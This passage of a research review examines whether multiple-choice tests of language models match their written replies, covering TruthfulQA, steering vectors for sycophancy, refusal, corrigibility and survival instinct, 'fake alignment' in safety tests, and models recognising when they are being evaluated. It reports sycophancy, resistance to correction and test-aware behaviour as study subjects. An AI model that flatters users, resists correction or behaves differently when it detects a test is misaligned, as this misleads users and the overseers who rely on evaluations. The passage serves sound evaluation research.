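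This may help explain the LoFiT result. Training on pairs directly rewards the kind of comparison that MC1 scores, so we should expect a large MC1 gain, and it is weaker evidence about the model's replies than the same gain from ITI would be. Fine-tuning on reference answers raised truthful writing while MC1 fell, which also suggests that a change in MC1 can be a poor guide to how truthfully a model writes.

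### Which explanation fits best

The evidence from TruthfulQA mostly suggests that the two tests measure different tasks. Ranking depends on the probabilities of fixed sentences the model may never write, while a reply depends on the most probable token at each step. This difference explains why the tests agree poorly on decoding rules, and why one version of TRACESTEER ranked answers better while its replies got much worse.

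Errors in the free-form scores explain less. Wang, Cao and colleagues also scored written answers with BLEURT, a model that measures whether a reply is closer to the true or the false reference answers. It moved in the opposite direction to GPT-4's truthfulness score in only 4 of their 31 comparisons, while MC1 did so in 11. In seven of the nine cases where MC1 and truthfulness disagreed about a decoding rule, BLEURT moved the same way as GPT-4. (Absolute scores are much less reliable. GPT-4 judged 90% of the unmodified Llama 2 7B's answers informative in Wang, Cao and colleagues' test, and GPT-5 mini judged only 5% informative in Zhan and colleagues'.)

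ITI's early results fit the view that models encode more knowledge than their written answers show, but newer evidence suggests that steering often makes models more cautious rather than drawing out that knowledge. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. This raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18–44 points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2–5 points on wrong answers they kept repeating. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even when the model had given that answer in another attempt. This isn't a direct test of ITI, because they steered towards "unknown" rather than towards the truth.

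Answer habits could also affect the ranking, even though none of the options is "yes". Chandak and colleagues' model could usually pick the true option without seeing the question, so true and false answers must differ in style. An intervention that makes the model favour the style of true answers would improve its ranking without making it better informed.

One experiment could separate the four explanations. Researchers would take an activation edit and a decoding rule and sample 100 replies to each TruthfulQA question before and after each intervention. A judge model with the reference answers would sort the replies into true, false and evasive, and people would check a large sample. This would estimate the total probability of a true reply in any wording. The researchers would also rank a second set of reference answers, rewritten so that the true and false ones match in length and tone.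 For an intervention that raises MC1, the explanations predict different results:

- If the gain is an answer habit, it disappears on the rewritten answers.
- If ranking and writing are different tasks, the gain remains on the rewritten answers, but people find no more true replies than before.
- If the model had knowledge it wasn't writing, true replies already appear now and then among the original samples, and become common after the intervention.
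- If the free-form score is at fault, people find more true replies after the intervention and the judge model doesn't.

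## Whether steering measured on A/B questions carries over to written answers

On TruthfulQA, edits to activations usually moved the ranking score and the written answers in the same direction. Steering vectors also edit activations, so they might do the same for sycophancy or refusal. But researchers often build these vectors from A/B questions and then test them on more A/B questions, so a good score could reflect the format as much as the behaviour.

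### How contrastive activation addition works

Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA) for Llama 2 in 2023. The method starts from A/B questions about a behaviour. In an example from *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a language researcher called Mark rejects the claim that research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track. The prompt then asks whether that claim is true, with the options (A) Agree and (B) Disagree. The sycophantic answer is B because it matches Mark's view.

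The method has five steps:

1. Write out each question twice, once followed by the letter that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter.
2. Run the model on both versions and save the activations at the letter, in one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The text before the letter is identical, so the difference can only come from the letter and what it means in that question.
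4. Average the differences over several hundred questions. The result, v, is the steering vector.
5. While the model answers a new prompt, add the vector to that layer's activations: new activation = old activation + α × v.

Here α is the multiplier that sets the strength and direction of the steering.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding this average difference to all the activations for the opposed answers brings them closer to their matching partners, measured by mean squared distance, than adding any other single vector would. This follows because the mean minimises squared error. But the average includes everything that consistently separates the two sets of answers, whether or not it has to do with the behaviour.

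### What else the vector may contain

Suppose the sycophantic answer is A in 70% of the questions. The average then gives "A minus B" a weight of 0.7 and "B minus A" a weight of 0.3, so the vector still contains 0.4 of the "A minus B" difference. Adding the vector would make the model choose A more often, whatever the question.

Researchers can cancel a bias towards one letter by making each letter the sycophantic answer equally often, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* does in its 450 questions. But the steering vector may still capture more than sycophancy. If Mark disagrees with a statement, agreeing with him means answering "Disagree", yet a model may represent agreeing with a person and saying "Agree" in similar ways. A vector for agreeing with people could then push the model towards saying "Agree", an answer bias like the habit of saying "yes" on POPE.

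If a model is already sycophantic, a strong push of this kind lowers its A/B score in both directions. Here is a made-up model that gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 0.90 on every question, with A and B correct equally often. The push changes the log-odds of A, the natural logarithm of its probability divided by B's, by 3:

| | Sycophantic answer is A | Sycophantic answer is B | Average |
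| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Push towards A | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Push towards B | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

The model's score can rise only a little on half the questions but can fall a lot on the other half. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that steering in either direction made the model less sycophantic.

### Early comparisons on Llama 2

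In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues reported that their steering vectors changed open-ended replies as well as A/B answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues questioned how well the effect carried over to open-ended replies in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024). They instructed Llama 2 7B Chat never to let users change it, then added a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. When they asked the model to authorise a more formal tone and gave it two options, it chose "Yes, I authorize this change". Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

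This striking contrast comes from one sampled reply to one prompt, and another example from the same paper shows why that matters. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but at the word that settled the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Without steering, none of the ten most probable words favoured the immediate option. The vector had clearly changed the model even though the reply didn't show it, and a second sample might well have given the opposite answer.

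In a larger test, the researchers also had GPT-4 write a matching and an opposing reply to each open-ended prompt, then measured how steering changed the probability of each reply. The corrigibility vector's effects were erratic. Like MC2, this test is limited because the tested model didn't write any of the replies.

Im and Li compared CAA with three other ways of calculating a steering vector, using Llama 2 7B Chat and seven behaviours. They found similar patterns on A/B questions and in written answers. CAA had the highest A/B scores for all seven behaviours and the largest effect on written answers for four. The two formats agree on which method is best, but this doesn't show that a vector built from A/B answers works on written ones, because Im and Li built new vectors for the written test from full-text answers instead of letters.

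The size of the effect on each behaviour matched much less closely between the two tests. The table shows the difference between steering with CAA towards a behaviour and steering away from it, measured by the average probability of the matching letter for A/B questions and by GPT-4's rating from 1 to 10 for written replies.

| Behaviour | A/B difference, percentage points | Written difference, rating points |
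| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 64 | 0.4 |
| Corrigibility | 61 | 2.3 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 | 0.2 |
| Self-awareness | 50 | 0.8 |
| Survival instinct | 40 | 0.9 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 | 0.4 |
| One-boxing (a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory) | 33 | 2.7 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.5. With seven behaviours, that is compatible with no relation, but it doesn't support the idea that a large A/B effect predicts a large written one. Refusal had the largest A/B effect and one of the smallest written effects. Im and Li tuned the steering strength for the A/B test, up to 3 in either direction, and fixed it at 1 for writing. This may be why the written effects are small, though it doesn't obviously explain why the behaviours rank so differently on the two tests.

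### Sycophancy that the A/B score misses

*Don't Blame The Preferences* gives the clearest case of a vector that changes writing without the expected change in A/B answers. Its researchers built CAA vectors for three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each vector on 300 new A/B questions and on 20 open-ended prompts in which a user seeks approval for something dubious, such as investing a student loan in rare sneakers. GPT-4.1-mini rated the written replies from 0 to 100 for sycophancy. These are the results at the strongest settings:

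| Model | Measure | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | A/B probability | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| | Written rating | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | A/B probability | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| | Written rating | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | A/B probability | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Written rating | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |

Steering towards sycophancy raised the rating of written answers by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, while the A/B score fell in all three models. Weaker steering raised the A/B score in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but by less than 0.02.

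The researchers noticed that strong steering made the model lean towards "Agree" even when the sycophantic answer was "Disagree". To test whether the vector favoured the word "Agree" or the letter A, they swapped the options so that "Agree" moved from A to B. A 'letter' effect would still push towards A after the swap, while a 'word' effect would now push towards B. In SmolLM3, a push of 3.5 towards A (in log-odds) became a push of 1.4 towards B. If the two effects simply add, the vector pushed by about 2.5 towards "Agree" and by about 1.1 towards the letter A.

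The published averages imply that steering raised the log-odds of answering A by about 1.6 on questions where A was the sycophantic answer and by about 5.4 where B was. Unlike the uniform push in the made-up example, steering here both moved the model towards A and made its choices depend less on what the user had said.

The "Agree" explanation fits the other two models less well. Tülu 3's vector hardly favoured either letter with the options in their original order. But even without steering, swapping the options lowered the model's score from 0.79 to about 0.69, judging by the published figures. That is three times the drop from steering it strongly towards sycophancy.

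A high starting score may be part of the problem in all three models. Im and Li separately examined A/B questions on which unsteered Llama 2 already preferred the target answer. On these questions, steering towards the behaviour made that answer less probable by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. CAA is designed to move answers that oppose the behaviour towards ones that match it, and nothing in the method prevents it from shifting answers that already match. A model that is sycophantic on 80% of questions before steering has many such answers.

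The written result has its own weakness, because all 20 prompts ask for agreement. A vector that only made the model say "yes" would also raise the rating, and SmolLM3's vector did push towards "Agree". A better set would include questions where the flattering answer is "no", such as "I've stopped backing up my thesis. Is that a mistake?"

### The layer that works best on A/B questions

The effect of a vector also depends on the layer. The researchers chose each model's layer by how far steering could move the A/B score in both directions combined. For OLMo 3 that was layer 13, where steering towards sycophancy raised the written rating by only 0.8 points, compared with 7.2 at layer 15.

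For Tülu 3, A/B results were a poor guide to choosing the steering layer. Steering at layer 28 increased A/B sycophancy the most, by 0.21 in log-odds, just ahead of 0.19 at layer 15. On written prompts, steering at layer 15 raised the rating by 27.0 points. The researchers didn't test layer 28 on written prompts, but the nearest layers they did test, 27 and 30, raised the rating by only 1.5 and 4.0 points. A developer who chose the layer by A/B gains alone would probably have concluded that the vector had almost no effect on the model's written replies.

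### Controls with random directions

Any large enough change to a model's activations might alter its answers, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. At layer 15, three random vectors raised sycophancy in written answers by an average of 4.0 points for SmolLM3 and 1.0 for Tülu 3. The CAA vectors raised it by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 27.0 for Tülu 3, which is good evidence that the effect came from the vector's direction and not just its size.

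The A/B scores separated the CAA vector from the random vectors much less clearly. For Tülu 3, the CAA vector raised the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 0.19, and one random vector raised them by 0.15.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran a larger set of controls on A/B questions. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, CAA moved the probability of the target answer an average of 12 percentage points in the intended direction. Random vectors had almost no effect on average, and the same was true of vectors Raj built from the same questions after randomly swapping which answer counted as showing the behaviour.

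These controls show that the vectors contain something systematic from the pairs, but not whether that something is the behaviour. A vector for the letter A would also beat a random direction. To separate the behaviour from the letter, researchers have to keep the vector fixed and change which answer each letter stands for.

### Controls with remapped labels

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built pairs of prompts from NormBank, a dataset of social norms. The prompts in each pair differ in details of the scenario. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They attached no answer letter to the prompts and took the activations just before the model would answer.

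The vectors were calculated with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected. The labels were then reassigned without changing the vectors. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, the vector for "expected" should favour A if it encodes the meaning, or C if it encodes the original letter.

With the original labels, steering raised the target answer's log-probability by 4.6 relative to the answer it was steering away from. Under the five other label assignments, steering produced a shift of 3.0 to 4.1 towards the old letter. The shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −1.0 to 2.2, so under some assignments steering favoured the wrong meaning.

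Letters usually appear in a fixed order on the page, so Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the rows and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. Together with all six label assignments, this made 108 combinations. In all four models, the vectors depended more on the label's place in its series (A, X and 1 all come first) than on its row. The label's place also had a larger effect than the option's meaning in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, but meaning had the larger effect in Qwen2.5. In every model, the effect of the label's place was weaker with X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 than with A/B/C.

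The depth of the steered layer seems to matter a great deal. Halfway through the models, the vectors followed the meaning slightly more than the letter. Three quarters of the way through, where Gao and colleagues ran their main test, the vectors clearly followed the letter more. Depth may also explain an exception in their results. On a second dataset of social judgements, where they steered three of the four models at middle layers, the average effect followed the meaning under all five new assignments.

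A partial remedy is to calculate a vector under each of the six assignments and average them. This reduced the letter's advantage in every model and reversed it in two. The averaged vector conveyed the meaning better than the ordinary one. When the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", its effect was 3.9, compared with 2.8. But it did worse on the original A/B/C test, the standard one, where its effect was only 1.3, compared with 4.6.

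The vectors that Panickssery and colleagues published for Llama 2 did better on this check. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors still had 94% to 110% of their original effect. That fits the finding about depth, since the published method steers Llama 2 7B at layer 13 of 32. It also means that if these vectors fail on written replies, a preference for one letter can't be the reason.

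### The published vectors in both formats

Gao and colleagues tested the published vectors on both formats with Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat. Three judge models rated 918 written replies from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the middle rating. On a sample of 180 replies, these ratings correlated at 0.93 with human scores, which makes the judging more trustworthy than in the other steering studies here. The A/B column gives the change in the log-probability of the matching answer relative to the other answer:

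| Behaviour | Model | A/B change | Written change (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.8 | +0.3 (−0.7 to 1.2) |
| | 13B | +3.8 | +2.7 (1.7 to 3.8) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.8 | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.0) |
| | 13B | +3.8 | +0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.3 | +1.7 (1.0 to 2.6) |
| | 13B | −0.7 | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.1) |

Averaged over the two models, refusal rose on A/B questions but not in written answers, sycophancy rose in written answers but not on A/B questions, and hallucination rose in both. But in written answers, the increase in hallucination is clear only in the 13B model, and the increase in sycophancy only in the 7B model.

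Llama 2 may have already refused nearly all the requests before steering, which would leave little room for refusal to increase. This would explain why GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, recorded an average change of 0.00 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00. To get that result, it must have given practically every steered reply the same score as the unsteered one. Requests that the model refuses about half the time would be a fairer test of whether the vector can increase refusal.

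### Four newer tests with 24 prompts per behaviour

Raj tested sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in writing on four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer by A/B results, then chose the strength that moved the A/B score most while keeping the plausible loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice tests within three percentage points. Each model then replied to 24 prompts per behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which were steered. The average ratings were:

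| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose when Raj steered towards it and fell when Raj steered away from it. Steering away from refusal reduced it, but steering towards it didn't increase it. Hallucination rose with steering in either direction.

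The hallucination vectors carried over to new closed questions. On 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which Raj hadn't used to build or tune the vectors, the vectors moved answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases (four models, each steered in two directions). Unfamiliar questions alone therefore don't explain why the vectors failed on written answers, and the change of format is the more likely reason.

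General damage to the model could explain why hallucination rose in both steering directions, because a model that is worse at reasoning or recalling facts will make more false statements. Raj's limit on lost accuracy didn't rule this out, since it relied on multiple-choice tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require written solutions, the same settings lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, though Raj used only 64 problems and the drop was clear in just 14 of 56 settings. Running the random vectors on the written prompts would have tested the damage explanation directly, but Raj used them only on A/B questions.

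Some steered replies never ended. With Llama 3.1, this happened on 7 of the 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered it towards hallucination. Raj left those prompts out of the results for that model, so the averages exclude some of the most obvious failures. An A/B test reads only the probabilities of the two answers, so it can't detect this problem. Nobody checked GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings against human ratings.

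### Why the studies disagree about hallucination

Gao and colleagues report that steering towards hallucination increased it in written answers, while Raj found the same small increase from steering in either direction. Most of the apparent conflict comes from Llama 2 13B, which Raj didn't test. Gao and colleagues' increase in that model was 27% of their rating scale. Raj's increase of about 0.22 is 5 or 6% of the rating scale. In Llama 2 7B, which both studies tested, Gao and colleagues' increase was only 3% of their scale and could be due to chance.

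The choice of layer is unlikely to be the reason. For hallucination in Llama 2 7B, Raj's procedure chose layer 13, the same layer as the published method. Steering strength may matter more, because Gao and colleagues followed the published settings, with the vector at double strength for written replies, while Raj lowered the strength wherever accuracy fell too far. The prompts and the judges' instructions also differed. Raj doesn't report scores for written answers for each behaviour within each model, so readers can't check whether the two studies agree on Llama 2 7B.

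In Pres and colleagues' probability test, subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama 2 7B made false replies less probable, but adding it had no consistent effect. Together, the studies provide evidence that steering shifts Llama 2 13B's written answers in the expected direction, but they support little else. Adding and subtracting the vector in the 13B model, and comparing the results with those from random vectors, would show whether that effect is specific to hallucination.

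### How firmly each behaviour transfers

The evidence that steering affects written replies is strongest for sycophancy, where the effect is fairly well established. Steering towards sycophancy clearly raised it in written replies from Llama 2 7B, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, and on average across Raj's four models. The increases in Llama 2 13B and OLMo 3 were smaller and less certain. But the A/B score is a poor measure of this effect. In all three recent studies, it would have been little help in predicting the rise in written sycophancy. When Raj rebuilt the sycophancy vectors from questions on a single topic and tested them on that topic, steering towards sycophancy changed the A/B score by between −1 and +3 percentage points.

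Steering away from sycophancy, as a developer would normally want to do, usually lowers both the A/B score and the written score. In Raj's single-topic tests, the A/B score fell in seven of eight cases, by up to 26 points, and the written rating fell from 2.29 to 1.35. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found smaller written reductions of 5 to 11 points out of 100, and only OLMo 3's was clearly more than chance. The A/B reductions in that study are harder to interpret because SmolLM3's and OLMo 3's scores fell by similar amounts when the researchers steered them toward sycophancy.

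A large gain on A/B questions is weak evidence that steering will make a model refuse more often in practice. None of the three studies that scored written refusals found a clear increase over the unsteered model. Im and Li's difference of 0.4 is between the two steering directions, so it can't show an increase by itself. Reducing refusal may be easier, but the only evidence is a single result from Raj, which excludes the prompts where Llama 3.1 never finished.

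For corrigibility, whether steering carries over from A/B questions to written answers is still largely untested. Im and Li found a difference of 2.3 rating points, which suggests that steering can change corrigibility in written replies, at least in Llama 2 7B, but they built their vectors from written answers. For vectors built from A/B letters, the later evidence against transfer comes from Pres and colleagues, who reported one reply about a formal tone and erratic results on text that GPT-4 wrote.

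## Whether forced-choice safety tests and written answers agree

Steering models towards refusal changed their A/B answers more than their written replies. In 2023, researchers reported the opposite mismatch in unsteered models. Almost all of the written replies were safe, but many of the models did badly when they had to pick the safer of two replies.

### Safe replies, poor choices

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) tested 14 chat models on questions about fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and civic virtue, using two forms of each question. In the open form, the model replied freely and GPT-4 judged whether the reply was harmful. In the multiple-choice form, the model chose between a safe reply and a harmful one. In one question, a user asks whether it is all right to urinate anywhere in a park. The safe option is an apology and a warning that this is illegal,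 and the harmful one begins "Of course!"

As a control, the researchers put 100 science questions to the same models in both forms. These are the percentages of safe or correct answers for six models:

| Model | Safety, written | Safety, multiple choice | Science, written | Science, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 96 | 95 | 90 |
| Claude | 99 | 85 | 96 | 89 |
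| Qwen-14B | 99 | 69 | 88 | 86 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 100 | 45 | 84 | 66 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 85 | 17 | 66 | 71 |
| MOSS-SFT | 95 | 11 | 58 | 52 |
| Average of all 14 | 95 | 51 | 82 | 76 |

Wang and colleagues combined the two safety results in two scores. For each of n questions, O is 1 if the written reply is safe and M is 1 if the model picks the safe option. Otherwise they are 0. The bracket [O = M] is 1 when the two results match and 0 when they don't:

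- Consistency Score = (1/n) × Σ [O = M]
- Consistent Safety Score = (1/n) × Σ [O = M] × (O + M)/2

Suppose a model passes four of ten questions in both forms, passes five only in writing, and fails one in both. Its Consistency Score is 50%, and its Consistent Safety Score, the share of questions passed in both forms, is 40%. A model that was harmful every time in both forms would get a perfect Consistency Score, so that score does not measure safety by itself. The Consistent Safety Score can never be higher than the multiple-choice score, so any fault in the multiple-choice test carries over to it.

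### A learned style or trouble with the format

Wang and colleagues argue that safety training covered too narrow a range of examples, so the models learned what a safe reply looks like but not what makes it safe. They call this shallow learning "fake alignment", a term they don't use to mean deliberate deception. A rival explanation is that weak models are bad at multiple-choice questions in general.

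The results on science questions are evidence against the rival explanation. The average gap between formats was 5 points on science questions and 44 on safety questions, and ChatGLM2 did better on science when it was given answer options.

But the safety test had stricter scoring. The researchers asked each question several times with the options in different positions, and the model passed only if it picked the safe option every time. They describe no such rule for the science test. With two options in two orders, a model guessing at random would pass 25% of questions, and one that always picked the first option would pass none. Three models scored below 25%, so a preference for one position probably explains part of their results.

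The strict rule can't easily explain all of the gap between ChatGLM2's science and safety scores. If the science questions had four options and the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, its score of 71% means it knew about 61% of the answers. It would have passed at least that share of the science questions under the strict rule, but it passed only 17% of the safety questions.

Still, general ability clearly matters. Across the 14 models, the multiple-choice safety scores have a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the multiple-choice science scores, but only about 0.5 with the safety scores for written replies. Both correlations are new calculations from the published scores, and the second may be low partly because nearly all the written scores are close to 100%. Both explanations are probably partly true.

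In one experiment, researchers trained ChatGLM2 and MOSS-SFT to write the safe options as replies to the open questions. Both models then scored 100% on the written answers. ChatGLM2's multiple-choice score rose from 17% to 29%, while MOSS-SFT's fell from 11% to 7%, so both still usually failed to pick the text they had learned to write.

In the second, they trained five models on multiple-choice questions built from a different set of more than 900 safety questions. Nearly all the Consistent Safety Scores ended up above 80%, and ChatGLM2's rose by 69 points. But a model could have raised its score by learning to pick the apology. In all five examples that the paper prints, the safe option begins with "I'm sorry", and the researchers made the training options in the same way. They could have tested for this by pairing harmful options that open with an apology with safe ones that don't.

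A forced choice also removes the option to refuse, which is the reply that safety training most often teaches. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on questions about hazardous knowledge. The two small models tested almost never refused in multiple choice, even on questions they usually refused in open form. They also picked the right option about as often on those questions as on ones they never refused. Accuracy on such a test therefore measures what a model knows, not whether it would refuse to share it.

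### Models from 2026

The gap persists in much stronger models, though it looks smaller. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 220 questions in both forms to five models available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. These are the percentages of safe or correct answers:

| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Written | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
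| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The MMLU result is a better control than the science questions used in 2023. All five models did better on MMLU questions when they could see the options, so trouble with the format can't explain why they did worse on safety questions. Some of the MMLU gap comes from questions that don't make sense without their options. Dropping three of these reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the half of the test that used the models directly.

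The difference in scoring methods is a bigger problem. A program read the letter answers, while a judge model graded the written replies, so a lenient judge could produce the same gaps on the safety tests. Unlike a letter answer, a written reply can also avoid taking sides.

The format also affects comparisons between models. On multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 gave a non-sycophantic answer 57% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 42%. When the models wrote free-form answers, the order reversed, with Opus 4.6 at 75% and GPT-5.2 at 60%. With 70 questions, some of this reversal could be chance, but a buyer who wanted the less sycophantic model would choose differently depending on the test.

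Testers can also change the format by accident. Gringras ran the main benchmarks through a system that splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model, and combines the results. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the copies wrote free answers that the last step converted to a letter. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points. In a follow-up with 200 questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models and none of it for the fifth.

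### Political opinions without the forced choice

Tests of values and opinions depend just as much on the format, even though they have no harmful option to avoid. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

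When the researchers showed ten models the options without forcing them to choose, Zephyr and three versions of GPT never picked one, and a fourth version of GPT did so only once. Even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, the models stressed that they couldn't express an opinion in 95 and gave arguments for both sides in 63.

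They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for prose, such as a blog post, but still told them to agree or disagree clearly. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority answer on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23, always from agreeing in multiple choice to disagreeing in prose.

Röttger and colleagues report that the written answers were more right-leaning and libertarian. But reversals that all go in the same direction look like answer bias. If a model agrees more readily when it picks an option, or disagrees more readily in an essay, its politics will appear to shift depending on which propositions are affected. Asking about each proposition and its negation in both formats would distinguish a political view from a habit of disagreeing.

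Written answers weren't stable either. Small changes to the prompt produced contradictory answers on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral, compared with 23 and 14 in multiple choice. Asking for an essay is closer to how people use these models, but a single essay is poor evidence that a model will consistently take the same position.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, and cites evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. This is a fair reason to use the test to compare questionnaire answers, but it doesn't show whether the models' writing leans the same way.

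### Stated values and written advice

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared how 25 models described themselves with the advice they gave. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. The models replied in their own words, and a judge model matched each reply to an action. In one dilemma, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone the researchers asked preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

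To compare the models' advice with their self-descriptions, the researchers kept only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that no answer was obviously right. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These two numbers are on different scales, and some dilemmas may simply make the impulsive action attractive. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that a model's self-rating, relative to other models, often failed to predict how its advice compared with theirs.

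Questionnaires written for people may not suit chatbots. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 new items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. The models' answers fell into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 written replies from the same models, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

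The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and human ratings averaged 0.09 across the five traits, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, the trait closest to refusal, it was −0.14, although people rated this trait most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

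For one trait, responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-descriptions agreed more closely with judge models' ratings than with people's, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.18 respectively. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests). Still, a developer who checked the questionnaire only against judge models might wrongly conclude that it worked.

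Some of the gap between stated values and actions remains even when the question format stays the same. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used closed questions for both. They asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 combinations of country and topic, then had them choose between two actions. GPT-4o-mini's choice conflicted with its stated position in 15% of cases. The paper's main figure, an F1 score of 0.56, looks much worse because it excludes cases where the model endorsed the value both times. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a weak match between stated values and choices in both humans and models.

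### Questions that reveal what they measure

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, offer an explanation for the tidy self-descriptions. They gave eight open models two questionnaires about values, which produced similar rankings of those values, with an average correlation of 0.74. They also took prewritten replies to everyday questions, used people's ratings to link each reply to particular values, and ranked the values by the probability each model assigned to the replies. This ranking had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the questionnaire rankings. As with TruthfulQA's MC2, the models didn't write the replies, so this is only indirect evidence about their writing.

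Models may be able to tell what a questionnaire item measures. When the researchers asked models to name the trait or value behind each item, the average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 for questionnaire items, but 0.09 for the everyday replies. They then reworded a personality questionnaire to hide its purpose. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewording, the intended trait explained 24% of the variation in the models' answers, down from 49%. On a values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could be chance. So at least some of the consistency in the personality answers came from obvious wording rather than a stable tendency.

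### Whether multiple choice gives the test away

The layout of a question may reveal that it is a test, just as its wording can reveal which trait it measures. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters whether various prompts were tests, and why. In models below 5 billion, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons. Near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, as the models more often mentioned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark they remembered.

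An experiment supports models' stated reasons, though these may not be their real ones. Singh and Chaudhary rewrote 200 prompts that models had confidently classed as tests, removing the test-like wording. On average, this changed the classification 48% of the time.

Earlier researchers had trained simple classifiers on model activations to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, and treated their success as evidence that models recognise tests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained one on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, then rewrote real user messages as exam-style questions. The classifier labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. Making messages more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect on the classifier's labels.

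When Devbunova trained the classifier on both kinds of text in both formats, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. This might mean the model represents the difference between testing and ordinary use. But the conversational "test" examples all came from one dataset, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that dataset.

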